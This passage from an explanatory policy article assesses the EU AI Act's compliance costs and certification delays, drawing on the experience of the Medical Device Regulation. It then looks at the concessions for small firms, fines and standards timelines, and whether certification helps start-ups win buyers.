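The EU's Medical Device Regulation offers evidence of what companies did under a similar law. It replaced older, looser rules in May 2021. It required manufacturers to get new certificates for many devices already on sale, and it moved most software used for diagnosis or treatment into classes that need assessment by a notified body. Many software firms that had declared their own products safe needed an outside assessment for the first time.

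The change overloaded the notified bodies. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, manufacturers reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. More than half planned to remove products from their range, and almost half had stopped, or intended to stop, treating the EU as their first choice for the approval of new devices. MedTech Europe wanted looser rules, and some of the answers were again intentions. But EU legislators evidently took the problem seriously, because in 2023 they extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

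This comparison probably overstates the danger for most stand-alone AI systems. Medical manufacturers faced long waits because they needed certificates from a small number of notified bodies, whereas the maker of a hiring or credit tool assesses its own product. The medical rules also forced firms to certify old products again, and many withdrew those that no longer earned enough. The AI Act exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, so firms have less reason to withdraw them.

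The comparison fits better where an AI system needs a notified body, as some biometric products will. The CEPS study estimated that a new certificate for one average AI system would cost €23,000, including about 50 hours of work by the notified body. A security certificate for software takes about three months in France and up to two in the Netherlands. If AI certification took more than a year, most of that time would probably be spent on waiting, questions and corrections rather than testing. The delay would then depend more on how many bodies the member states approve than on what the Act requires.

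Makers of medical AI will have to satisfy both laws, but compliance may not be enough to get their tools to patients. 송 reports that Ricardo Baptista Leite, who heads the organisation HealthAI, said a compliant tool can still fail if health systems have no way to pay for it or no staff trained to use it. If a hospital in Milan gets an AI tool two years after one in Boston, certification may explain only part of the delay.

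### What relief do smaller firms get?

The Act makes several concessions to firms with fewer than 250 employees that stay below certain financial limits. They get simpler documentation and quality procedures and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and notified bodies must take their size into account when setting fees.

Fines are lower for small firms as well. For breaches of most high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for a small firm is the lower of the two amounts. If the Dutch firm has a turnover of €1 million, it can be fined at most €30,000, which is less than most estimates of what compliance costs. An authority can also take the firm's only product off the market, so ignoring the law would still be unwise.

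Under the original rules, a firm lost the concessions when it hired its 250th employee. The German AI Association objected in its statement on the AI Omnibus that the original support clause had left out "a critical group" (KIBV, 2026). The European Commission had proposed extending the simplified documentation and the special treatment on fines to small mid-caps, which have up to 749 employees. This helps growing companies but doesn't change anything for the Dutch firm, which already qualified.

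The relief also cuts paperwork more than testing. A ten-person firm may write a shorter file, but it needs as many graded applications as a large one to show that its tool treats men and women alike. Raposo, writing for Verfassungsblog, calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real".

Compliance also takes time. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and reports that about 35 were planned. If the cybersecurity standard moves at the pace of the first one, it will gain legal effect in mid-April 2027. A firm that started then would finish between October 2027 and April 2028, but the duties for stand-alone systems start in December 2027. A large company can put separate teams on several standards, while in a ten-person firm the same engineer may have to work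 through them one after another and also finish the product.

### Can the rules help small firms sell?

The Commission argued in 2021 that small firms could gain more from the Act than large ones. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool from a well-known supplier relies partly on the supplier's reputation. A start-up has no such reputation, but the bank can check its CE marking and technical file. One set of rules for 27 countries also helps a firm that cannot afford a lawyer in each.

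Some indirect evidence for this comes from a study of a regulatory sandbox for financial start-ups, which found that the capital firms raised increased by an average of 15% over the two years after they entered. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention. But regulators choose which firms to admit, and may have picked those that would have attracted money anyway.

The argument is weaker for self-assessed products, because the start-up awards itself the CE marking. A cautious buyer will want to see the test results behind it. If the Dutch firm can show a German employer that its tool shortlisted 90% of suitable men and 88% of suitable women, it has an advantage over a rival that never measured the difference. The firm could publish such results without the Act, but the Act requires the rival to test too, so an honest firm no longer bears a cost that its rival avoids.

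Some products will fail that test. The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that would be unprofitable if its maker had to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission accepted that such software might never reach the European market and considered this the right result.
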